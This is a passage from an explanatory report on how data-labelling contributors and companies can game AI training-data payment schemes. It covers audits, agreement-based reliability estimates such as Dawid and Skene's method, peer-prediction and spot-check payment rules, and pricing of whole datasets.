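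In distributed training, each participant keeps its own data and sends changes to a shared model. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one participant can inflate its measured contribution, usually without much loss of accuracy. Most of the experiments used ten simulated participants and standard sets of small images. The gains went mainly to participants who had started near the bottom of the ranking. Ten hospitals training a model together might resemble this setting, but most paid annotators never handle the model.

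The company that pays can also manipulate the influence scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains a model can change which examples appear most influential while keeping its accuracy similar. The study used simple classifiers, and its example of a financial motive was a company colluding with data sellers to raise their pay.

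Keating and colleagues showed that a company that wants to pay less can reduce authors' share of the payments by up to 62.5%, even when an independent third party measures the influence. They tested this on a small text model trained on 20 books, and the reduction was only 16.7% with a different attribution method. The manipulation also lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of text in the authors' work from 68% to 48%, though its writing became easier to match to a particular book. A milder version cut the authors' share by 9% and reduced accuracy to about 61%. Few companies would accept even that loss of accuracy in a commercial product, but it isn't known whether a large model would lose as much for the same cut in payments.

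These experiments involved no real contributors or payments, so they show that manipulation is possible but not how often people would do it. Opening a second account takes much less skill than any of the manipulations the researchers tested, and is probably the more likely problem in an ordinary crowd.

It is unclear whether any company already pays contributors by measured influence. Wang and colleagues say attribution is widely used to value data and compensate its providers, but the research they cite includes Ghorbani and Zou's, which only calculated what patients' records would be worth. Keating and colleagues still treat payment by influence as a proposal, and they focus on authors, who may each have written a whole book in the training data. A scheme for caption writers or chatbot raters would have to divide the money among thousands of people, most of whose effects on the model are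 too small to measure reliably.

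## Detecting gaming by audits and statistical comparison

Every pay rule described so far lets contributors earn money in some way without reporting honestly, so requesters also try to catch those who do. They can recheck a random sample of the work, but this is slow and expensive. Comparing contributors by computer is cheap, though the results are easy to misread.

### Random audits and the size of the penalty

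Suppose gaming saves a contributor *c* dollars' worth of effort per item. The requester catches each gamed item with probability *q*, and the contributor then loses *L* dollars. Gaming doesn't pay if

qL > c.

If gaming an item saves a contributor 40 cents and the requester catches 5% of gamed items, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $8 to make gaming unprofitable. Catching 5% may require checking more than 5% of the work, because auditors can miss gaming. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to check 10%.

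A requester who pays $1 an item cannot easily take $8 from a contributor. Rejecting the gamed item costs the contributor $1, which would be enough only if the requester caught 40% of gamed items. Rejecting a whole batch costs the contributor more, but it also denies payment for honest work. Requesters can also abuse rejection, because they keep the rights to data they refuse to pay for, as *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) points out.

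The main penalty is therefore losing future work, through a lower approval rate or dismissal, which deters only people who expect to stay. The penalty also works only if requesters reject bad work. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, used Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Several prolific workers still labelled posts without reading them. The study attributes this to other requesters, who avoid rejecting work for fear of bad reviews from workers.

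Mistaken penalties weaken the deterrent too. If auditors wrongly condemn an honest item with probability *f*, the condition becomes

(q − f)L > c.

With *f* at 1%, the penalty in the example has to exceed $10 instead of $8, and honest contributors lose an average of 10 cents an item. If auditors penalize honest work as often as gamed work, no penalty is large enough to deter gaming.

### Auditing preferences

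An expert can check a science question against published research, but a choice between two chatbot responses may have no correct answer. Suppose careful people choose the more popular response 70% of the time, and so does the expert. A careful annotator will agree with the expert on 58% of comparisons, and someone who flips a coin on 50%. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other, the expert would have to check about 400 comparisons.

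Real preference data can be about this hard to audit. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that, on three of four datasets, an auditor would have to check 100 to 500 items per annotator, even if the auditor knew exactly how popular each answer was. The fourth dataset, where the choices were clearer, needed far fewer. If a company can pay experts to check several hundred ratings per annotator, it might as well pay them to do the rating.

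Gold questions make checking cheaper by limiting it to cases with clear answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 90 people from Prolific. Each person had to choose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. Those who passed got 92.2% of the other seven questions right, and those who failed got 81.1%. For the other 45, the gold questions included an instruction to choose a particular answer, and the gap was smaller, at 90.3% and 83.3%. Realistic gold questions therefore seem to be better at identifying careless people. But a gap of 11 percentage points is less than one question out of seven, and those seven also had fairly clear answers, so we can't infer who would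 be careful with a close call.

The experiment also doesn't show that gold questions made anyone more careful, because every participant had them and could earn the bonus. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of preference annotators with and without gold questions.

In theory, adding more gold questions has a limited effect when annotators respond to the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that these annotators will reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark, where the pass-or-fail verdict stays uncertain. Quadrupling the number of gold questions then only roughly halves the variance of the verdict. If annotators never changed their behaviour, a few more questions would make the verdict almost certain.

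### Estimating reliability from agreement

Requesters with no known answers can try to estimate each contributor's reliability from the labels alone. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Applied to posts that may contain an insult, it works like this:

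1. Guess the truth about each post from the votes. If one person in five sees an insult, start with a probability of 20%.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate how often each contributor reports an insult when there is one and when there isn't. Estimate how common insults are as well.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each post.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

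In step 3, the probability of each possible label is proportional to

(how common the label is) × (the chance of each contributor's answer if that label is true, all multiplied together).

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that multiplying the chances assumes contributors make mistakes independently of one another for a given true label. When they do, the method can be much more accurate than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were deliberately unhelpful. With three labels per product, Dawid and Skene's method was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the majority vote.

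Statistical comparison can fail badly when people share a blind spot. Suppose Ana, who speaks a dialect, labels 1,000 posts along with four people who don't speak it. All five recognise 100 open insults, but only Ana recognises another 100 that are coded in the dialect. All five correctly label the remaining 800 posts as harmless.

Each coded insult starts with a 20% probability of being an insult. In step 2, Ana appears to see insults in 9% of harmless posts, while the other four appear to miss 17% of insults and never raise a false alarm. Step 3 cuts the probability to about 0.1%, and further rounds reduce it to almost nothing. The method finally gives the other four a perfect score and Ana a false-alarm rate of 11%, although she is the only one who made no mistakes. The scores would be the same if the other four had noticed the coded insults and said "no" only because they expected everyone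 else to.

A larger minority can outweigh the majority. If three dialect speakers work with the same four people, the method accepts all the coded insults, which a majority vote would have missed. Three people are unlikely to report the same rare thing by chance, so the method treats their agreement as strong evidence.

But the three might instead agree because they don't speak the dialect and all pasted the posts into the same language model, which wrongly flagged 100 harmless posts as insults. The pattern of labels would be the same, so the method would label these posts as insults and estimate that the four honest contributors missed half of all insults. A majority vote would have labeled the posts correctly.

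Tests on AI models show similar problems with shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined the labels of nine AI judges on several datasets. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that the method can treat agreement on a false claim as evidence that it is true, and so underestimate how often models are wrong together.

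*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible remedy for contributors copying a language model's answers. The requester labels some items with a language model, then measures how much contributors agree with each other beyond what those labels would predict. This should remove the credit for copying that model, but the requester's labels must resemble the ones contributors copied.

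Opinions may have no single true label to estimate. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) therefore considers the method unsuitable for data in which the requester wants to preserve disagreement.

### Filters tested on known spammers

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters that score people by their labelling behaviour. Both datasets used in the tests still included people whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers, partly through attention checks. In one, 19 of the 123 people who had rated material for harm were spammers. In the other, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of the 207 respondents were spammers.

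The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. On the survey, they were never more accurate than assuming nobody was a spammer. Once they removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest participants.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly instead of choosing at random, and filters based on agreement are bad at catching this. *Brexit Means Brexit*, for example, removed workers who agreed with the majority of the other annotators less than 25% of the time. Someone who chose "neither" for every post would have passed, because most posts were neither for nor against Brexit.

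Two datasets aren't much evidence, and the earlier researchers may have misidentified some of the spammers. But Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable, mostly because the others no longer had the spammers' answers or any record of who the spammers were.

### Repeated items, timing and copied text

*How Humans Help LLMs* also recommends asking the same question twice, which can separate someone with an unusual view from someone clicking at random. But it doesn't catch people who follow a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, because they answer the same way both times.

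Honest people can also fail consistency checks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and only 59% of the time when their first preference had been slight. The sample was small, but a strict consistency rule would probably have removed some people who answered carefully both times.

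How consistent people are depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were a second time, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Inconsistency was also common among people who had passed attention checks. In one of their datasets, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, so removing inconsistent people would change the group's apparent opinion as well as reduce noise.

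Timing can show that a contributor answered too quickly to have read the item, but not much more. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of chatbot answers. Rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. A requester who treated hesitation as a bad sign might therefore penalise people for thinking carefully about a difficult choice.

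Near-duplicate text is good evidence that a contributor reused something, but it doesn't show who wrote it first or whether the accompanying rating was honest. A person who writes "Response A is more accurate" fifty times may have checked the facts each time. Duplicates are more suspicious when they include a detail that doesn't fit the item, such as a criticism of a recipe attached to an answer about tax. Partial-input tests can find patterns across a whole dataset, but they don't identify the people responsible, and AI-text detectors make many errors.

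### Written reasons in Community Alignment

If contributors explain their choices, an auditor can judge the explanations as well as the choices. The nurse who rejected the popular answer about a child's medicine could write that the dose was dangerous, and an auditor could check whether it was.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used written reasons for Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons collected in 2025. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They earned $28 to $90 an hour and were told to give their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

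Every annotator began with ten training tasks and had to explain every choice. About 9% of the training tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant. In one example, the user wanted an essay for a science project, and the three irrelevant answers were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two or more of these tests had to leave. Annotators worked in groups of 500. A group could start the main job only after it had passed 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of a sample of its explanations as medium or high quality.

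During the main job, annotators gave written explanations for 28% of their choices. The organisers removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI. Across the whole project they removed more than 350 people, compared with 3,603 annotators in the dataset.

These checks suit opinions better than a majority vote does, because an annotator can disagree with everyone else and still give a good reason. But contributors could pass the attention tests by skimming, and they can choose at random and then have a language model write a reason. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the people they removed had worked honestly, so the number of removals doesn't show how accurate the checks were.

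The checks may also have been harder on some honest people than on others. Annotators had to write their reasons in English so that auditors could read them, even if they had compared answers in Hindi or Italian. People with weaker English were probably more likely to write a thin explanation or get help from a translation tool. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and some of that trouble could easily look like carelessness.

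### How many of the accused are innocent

Suppose 100 of 1,000 contributors are gaming the task. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 people flagged, 45 (36%) are innocent. This share depends heavily on how common gaming is. If only 20 people were gaming, the same detector would flag 16 of them and 49 honest people, so about 75% of those flagged would be innocent. A requester who has already removed most of the cheats should therefore trust the detector's flags less than before.

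Requiring two flags helps a great deal if the checks make independent mistakes. In the original example, about 64 gamers and two honest people would fail both. But an honest person often fails both checks for the same reason. Suppose 50 of the honest contributors speak the dialect, and agreement checks flag 30 of them every time. With two agreement checks, those 30 people would make up nearly a third of the accused. The second check should measure something different, such as whether the person can explain the answer.

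### Appeals and who needs them

A detector is likely to misjudge people most often when their work looks unusual, as with dialect speakers and specialists, or when the requester knows little about them, as with newcomers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of annotators in a preference dataset called MultiPref. The average score was about 0.65, and most annotators below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A requester who removed everyone with a low score would have lost many people whose reliability was still largely unknown.

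Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. If all 125 flagged people appealed, and a second reviewer cleared 80% of the innocent and 10% of the gamers, 81 people would remain accused. Nine of them would be innocent, which is 11% of those accused, down from 36% before the appeals. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 63 hours, which a large project could pay for but a researcher with a small grant could not.

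On appeal, a second reviewer would need to see the item and hear the contributor's reasons, because repeating the original comparison would usually repeat any mistake. Contributors would also need to know what they were accused of. Even then, honest people may leave instead of appealing, while someone who makes a lot of money by gaming has good reason to appeal.

Requesters can reduce the harm of false accusations by deciding payment separately from removal. According to *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), Amazon suggests that requesters who are sure an account is a bot should both pay and report it. If requesters did the same with suspected gamers, an innocent person would still get paid for finished work, and the requester couldn't profit from a false accusation.

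A requester could find out how often a detector is wrong by having a reviewer judge both flagged and some unflagged contributors without knowing who was flagged. A reviewer who sees only flagged contributors will never find the 20 gamers the detector missed, and may look harder for faults in the 45 who were flagged but did nothing wrong.

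## Payment rules that make honest reports pay

Audits discourage gaming by penalising the people they catch. Economists and computer scientists have also designed payment rules that discourage it by making an honest answer earn more than a dishonest one. Some of these rules work even when nobody knows the right answer. But they all rest on assumptions about contributors and their data that often don't hold in data work for AI.

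### Paying for a forecast

Suppose an annotator is 74% sure that a post contains a coded insult, and an expert will later decide whether it does. The requester asks for a probability, and could pay $1 minus the difference between that probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if there is an insult and 0 if there isn't. Under this rule the annotator earns more by exaggerating. On average, reporting 74% earns 62 cents, while reporting 100% earns 74 cents.

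A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. A common one squares the difference:

payment = 1 − (x − r)²

Here r is the reported probability and x is the truth. If the annotator believes the probability is p, the payment will average

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The annotator controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. In the example, reporting 74% now earns 81 cents on average, and claiming certainty still earns 74 cents.

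This suits questions whose answers the requester will learn eventually, but many labels have no known answer to check them against.

### Forecasting a peer's answer

*Peer prediction* uses another contributor's answer in place of the correct answer when that is unknown. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The contributor gives only a label. The requester works out what that label implies about a peer's label, treats this as a forecast, and pays the contributor for it using a proper scoring rule.

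In the earlier example, coded insults appear in 10% of posts and each contributor notices half of them, so paying for plain agreement makes denying an insult more profitable than reporting it. A contributor can expect a peer to report an insult 37.3% of the time after seeing one and 4.6% of the time after seeing none. A requester who knows these rates treats "yes" as a forecast that a peer will report an insult with 37.3% probability, and "no" as a forecast of 4.6%. With the squared rule, someone who saw an insult earns 77 cents on average for saying "yes" and 66 cents for saying "no". Someone who saw nothing earns 96 cents for "no" and 85 cents for "yes". The honest answer earns more in both cases, even though a person who reports an insult still expects most peers to disagree.

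Honesty pays only if the peer is honest too. It is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to abandon it, but there are other equilibria. If everyone says "no" to every post, they each earn 99.8 cents a post without reading anything, compared with 94.3 cents when everyone is honest. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof that, with two contributors, one item and two possible answers, no rule can avoid this problem if it makes honesty an equilibrium and asks only for the answers.

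The requester also has to know how common coded insults are and how often people notice them, which may be what the project is meant to find out. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the requester can instead ask the contributors themselves or compare their answers across several items.

### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) asks the contributors. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. They earn money for accurate predictions, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The bonus for an answer is

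ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

Suppose a large crowd reads a post that contains a coded insult. Half notice it and predict that 37% will say "yes", while the other half predict 4.6%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 13%, but the actual share is 50%, so "yes" earns ln(0.50/0.13), or about +1.34. "No" is less common than predicted, at 50% instead of 77%, and earns −0.44. If the post contained no insult, "yes" would lose 0.87. A contributor who sees an insult is 74% sure it is there, so they can expect to gain about 0.76 by reporting it and lose 0.31 by denying it.

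The rule works because people who notice something tend to think it is more common than other people do. Each person should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common that person's answer is. An answer can earn the bonus without being the majority's, and the requester doesn't need to know any rates in advance.

But the original version needs an infinite number of respondents in theory, and many labelling projects buy only three or five labels per item. Later versions work with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, write that in one of them everyone earns the most by blindly giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that interfaces for reporting beliefs are awkward to build, and that people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". A prediction for every post would also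 take time, which contributors on piece rates have good reason to save.

### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh ask only for labels. Their rule pays two contributors for agreeing on the same item, then subtracts what they would earn by agreeing on different items:

payment = (1 if their labels for the same post match) − (1 if their labels for two different posts match)

Two people's labels for different posts can match only by coincidence or because both people favour the same answer, so subtracting these matches removes the reward for always giving the common answer. In the version that uses one pair of different posts for each shared post, every label counts once towards agreement and once towards the amount subtracted.

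A contributor who sees a coded insult and says "yes" will match a peer on that post 37.3% of the time. A peer says "yes" to a random other post 6.8% of the time. Reporting the insult therefore earns 0.373 − 0.068 = +0.305, and denying it earns 0.627 − 0.932 = −0.305. The table compares this rule with the others, in cents per post. Every row except the last assumes that peers are honest.

| | Plain agreement | Peer prediction with known rates | Dasgupta and Ghosh |
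|---|---|---|---|
| Sees an insult, says "yes" | 37 | 77 | +30.5 |
| Sees an insult, says "no" | 63 | 66 | −30.5 |
| Sees nothing, says "no" | 95 | 96 | +2.2 |
| Sees nothing, says "yes" | 5 | 85 | −2.2 |
| Average if everyone is honest | 91.5 | 94.3 | 4.1 |
| Average if everyone always says "no" | 100 | 99.8 | 0 |

Contributors who answer by tossing a coin also earn nothing on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof covers yes-or-no questions on similar items, and it assumes that contributors don't know who their peers are and do no worse than guessing when they try.

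The rule is expensive when contributors are looking for something rare. An honest contributor in the example averages only 4.1 cents a post, and individual payments range from −$1 to +$1. Few people would accept a job in which they might owe the requester money, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding $1 to every payment. Honest work then earns $1.041 a post, and always saying "no" earns $1. If reading a post takes 10 cents' worth of the contributor's time, the requester has to multiply all the payments by about 2.4 to make reading worthwhile, and pays $2.51 a post. The rule is much cheaper for things that appear in half of all posts, because agreement is then better evidence that people looked.

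### Contributors who know what their peers will miss

In the coded-insult example, everyone has the same chance of noticing an insult. The rule works less well when only some people can notice it. Ana, the dialect speaker, labels posts with four people who don't know the dialect. All five recognise the open insults in 10% of posts, but only Ana recognises the coded insults in another 10%. If she reports a coded insult, no peer will match her, while a peer says "yes" to a random post 10% of the time, so she earns 0 − 0.10 = −0.10. If she denies it, she earns +0.10. An honest report earns her more than a denial only when more than one in nine of her potential peers speak the dialect.

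This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof, because they assume that a contributor learns only "yes" or "no" from a post, whereas Ana also knows which insults the others will miss.

Preference ratings have a similar problem. Requesters can shuffle the order of the two chatbot answers, so that "first" and "second" each win half the time. The rule then subtracts 0.50 from the payment for either choice. Suppose a nurse rejects an answer that gives a dangerous dose, and 20% of the other raters would do the same. She earns 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 for her honest choice and 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30 for the popular one. Because the subtraction is the same for both, the rule gives her no more incentive to be honest than paying for agreement alone.

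She could do better under Prelec's rule. If people predicted that only 5% would choose the safe answer and 20% did, the safe answer would earn ln(0.20/0.05), or +1.39, and the popular answer would earn −0.17. But she would have to believe that more people share her knowledge than the crowd expects. Prelec and others have also used this idea to find the right answer when the majority is wrong, according to Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*.

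### More than two possible answers

Many labels aren't a simple yes or no. Suppose two honest contributors rate each post as harmless, mildly abusive or severely abusive, and their labels coincide this often:

| | Peer says harmless | Peer says mild | Peer says severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor says harmless | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Contributor says mild | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Contributor says severe | 2% | 8% | 10% |

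If Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule counts only exact matches, two honest contributors earn 28 cents a post, but they earn 35 cents if both call every abusive post "severe". They earn more because one label is "mild" and the other "severe" more often than chance would predict (8%, compared with 0.23 × 0.20, or 4.6%), and merging the two labels turns these disagreements into matches.

Shnayder and colleagues checked how often this problem arises in practice, using 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other. The condition that makes exact matching safe held about a third of the time on questions with three possible grades and never on questions with four or five.

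Their solution, *correlated agreement*, counts two labels as matching if they go together more often than chance would predict:

P(one says i and the other says j) − P(i) × P(j) > 0

"Mild" and "severe" now match, so honest contributors earn 35 cents. No strategy earns more on average, and anyone who ignores the posts earns nothing. But contributors who merge the two labels also earn 35 cents, so the rule doesn't reward separating mild abuse from severe. Roughly half of the course questions had labels that contributors could merge this way without penalty. The requester also has to know which labels go together, or estimate this from many items.

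Kong's rule needs neither. For yes-or-no questions, the requester splits the items that Ana and Ben have both labelled into two halves and calculates for each half

D = (both say yes × both say no) − (only Ana says yes × only Ben says yes).

The payment is the D of one half multiplied by the D of the other. Suppose that in one half both say "yes" to two posts and "no" to three, and only Ana says "yes" to one. D is then 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6. If D is 4 in the other half, each earns 24 units. If Ana says "no" to everything, D is zero and so is her pay. If she says "no" to a random half of the insults she sees, on average each D halves and her pay falls to a quarter.

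With more possible answers, D becomes the determinant of a larger table of counts. Kong proves that with twice as many items as possible answers, honesty earns at least as much on average as any other strategy, whatever the peers do. That means four items for a yes-or-no question and ten for a five-point scale. The items must be similar, each contributor must follow the same strategy on all of them, and contributors must not communicate with each other.

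A batch of four posts is enough only in theory if the thing to be labelled is rare. Two honest contributors looking for coded insults would get a nonzero payment in only about one such batch in 420, and it would sometimes be negative. Longer batches help, but the rewards for labelling rare things stay small and erratic.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) shows that no rule with the same guarantees can use fewer items. If one contributor rates items from one to five and the other says only yes or no, any such rule must pay the contributor who gives the five-point rating nothing on average. A requester who wants guarantees this strong therefore can't use one person's quick yes-or-no check to reward another's detailed ratings. Kong also offers a rule that needs only four items for any number of answers, but it protects only against a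 smaller set of strategies, such as swapping labels or ignoring the items.

These guarantees all concern average pay, so they can fail if the requester pays a bonus to everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. A dishonest strategy with a lower average score may still have a better chance of earning the bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* looks for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any cut-off. This requirement limits the choice to fairly simple scores.

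### A cheap cue that everyone can see

The main objection to peer prediction is that contributors can agree on the wrong thing. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. They can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and if they all grade on length, their grades will agree closely.

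The same could happen with the coded insults. Suppose half of all posts contain an exclamation mark, and everyone says "yes" to those and "no" to the rest. Two contributors' answers always match on the same post and match half the time on different posts, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 50 cents a post. Honest work pays 4.1 cents and takes longer. The subtraction doesn't prevent this because it penalizes giving every post the same answer, and these contributors' answers vary with the punctuation.

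A payment rule that uses only contributors' reports, without prior knowledge of how those reports should be related, can't distinguish agreement about insults from agreement about a cue such as exclamation marks. Gao and colleagues prove that when careful work takes effort and using the cue takes none, every such rule has some situation in which all contributors would be better off using the cue.

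Language models probably make the objection more serious than it was in 2016. Contributors who paste posts into the same model get similar answers without agreeing on a cue or even knowing that others are doing the same. The correction described earlier for copied model answers helps only if the requester guesses which model the contributors used.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that a cue is tempting only if it earns more than honest work, after allowing for the effort it saves. Honest work can compete when contributors agree strongly and the answers vary. If half of a set of pictures show a dog and everyone recognises it, honest labels earn 50 cents under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which is the most any yes-or-no cue can pay. The cue's only remaining advantage is that it saves time, but it saves very little because recognising a dog is quick. Honest work compares far worse with a cue when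 the task is to label coded insults. Peer prediction therefore seems safest for easy, balanced questions, but those are also the ones for which requesters can most easily write gold questions.

### Spot checks instead of peers

Gao and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The requester has a trusted person judge a random share of the items and pays contributors according to how well they match that person. Everything else earns a fixed amount. If careful work costs c, and on a checked item it earns G more than the cue would, the share of items to check is

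p = c ÷ G.

This is close to the deterrence condition for audits. If careful work costs a contributor 10 cents per item and gains them $1 when the item is checked, the requester has to check 10% of items. Careful work then pays regardless of what other contributors do.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction on the unchecked items doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, for every rule of this type they knew of. Suppose the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on unchecked posts, and everyone else is following the exclamation marks. A contributor who reads the posts properly loses 50 cents on each unchecked one, so the requester has to check 40% of posts instead of 10% to make up for it. Even if contributors could all switch to honest work together, they would prefer it only if the requester checked about 38%.

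There are several replies to this:

- Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks very wasteful at the scale needed. They also prove that with any chance, however small, that a trusted person labels each item, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium under their own rule. But they assume that contributors who make no effort can only guess, which rules out a shared cue.
- De Alfaro and colleagues (2015) arrange graders in layers. Trusted people check the top layer, and each layer below is compared with the one above. This saves checks, but everyone has to know which layer they are in.
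- Gao and colleagues count only the number of checks, as if the rewards were free. This makes sense for course grades but less so for wages.
- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, show that researchers had reached contradictory conclusions partly because they measured performance differently. They propose rating each peer-prediction rule by the amount of spot-checking that would work equally well, which lets a requester compare its cost with that of hiring experts.

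Spot checks also require a checker whose judgement the requester trusts. A nurse can reasonably judge whether a dose is dangerous, as can a dialect speaker whether a phrase is an insult. On matters of taste, spot checks pay contributors to match the checker's taste even when their own differs.

### Experiments with people

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people exploit these rules. Gao and colleagues list three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they didn't.

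One of the three, by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), is the comparison of fourteen incentive schemes mentioned earlier. Its bonuses were so small that it only weakly tests whether money tempts people to coordinate. Another, by Faltings, Pu and Tran (2014), gave people many possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for people to settle on the same uninformative one.

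*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online game that the same players repeated many times. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most players whose pay didn't depend on their peers' reports told the truth, so the payment rule seems to have caused the misreporting it was meant to prevent. Coordination would be more tempting in real labelling, where honesty usually takes more effort than coordinating, as it did not in this game, although contributors on a large platform rarely meet the same few peers repeatedly.

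Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system that relied on spot checks worked well over three years of a large university class. However, anonymous crowd workers aren't much like students, who hope for a good grade and may know their teaching assistants.

### Paying for whole datasets

Some contributors sell collections of measurements, texts or pictures instead of labelling items that others also see. Two such contributors have no items in common, but their collections should look alike if they drew their data from the same source.

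Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, apply this to buyers who want to know an average. Two contributors take measurements, and each one's pay falls with the squared gap between their averages:

penalty = (cN²/σ²) × (gap between the averages)²

N is the number of measurements the contributor agreed to take, c is the cost of each, and σ² is the variance of a single measurement. Suppose a contributor agrees to take 100 measurements at $1 each. Taking all 100 costs $100, and the random error in their average adds an expected penalty of $100, for a total of $200. Taking 50 and inventing the rest saves $50 but doubles that part of the penalty to $200, so the total rises to $250. The market sets the basic payment high enough to cover the expected penalty, so honest contributors don't lose money on average.

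A contributor who takes no measurements has to guess the average and could be wrong by any amount. Inventing data does worse than collecting it because the contributor doesn't know what the other person will submit, and their own measurements are the best available clue. This no longer holds if the other person also invents data. If both submit the number 7, for example, there is no gap between their submissions. Chen and colleagues prove that, as a result, no rule can make collecting real data the best choice regardless of what others do.

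Their rule looks only at the average and the number of measurements, and it assumes a bell-shaped distribution with a known spread. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, drop that assumption. In a simple version, their rule for pricing a contributor's data works like this:

1. Turn each text or picture into a list of numbers, or *features*, with a neural network.
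2. Pick one item at random from the other contributors' data.
3. For each feature, find what share of the others' remaining items score no higher than that item, and what share of the contributor's items do.
4. Square the difference between the two shares and average it over all the features. The larger the result, the less the contributor earns.

A larger honest dataset gives a steadier estimate of the first share, so it usually earns more. Lying can still help slightly, but the gain shrinks as the datasets grow. With 1,000 items on each side, the most anyone could gain by lying is 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more complicated version removes this gain entirely if the requester can describe in advance how likely different kinds of data are.

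Clinton and colleagues tested the simple version on written questions about articles. One contributor doubled a set of 500 real questions by adding fakes from a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 real questions, it rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Adding 1,000 AI-generated pictures of flowers to 1,000 real ones gave a similar result. Standard statistical tests also detected these fakes. But in simulations with simple numbers, a contributor could do better under each of those tests by adding some kind of invented data, which never worked under the new rule.

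That language model is tiny by current standards. A better one might write convincing fakes and also break the proofs' assumption that contributors know nothing about the source beyond their own data and what is public. Chen and colleagues note that someone who already knew the true average could submit copies of it and be paid as if for a perfect dataset. Similarly, a large language model trained on millions of similar questions may predict what other contributors will submit better than an honest contributor with only 500 questions can.

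### Honest data from a different source

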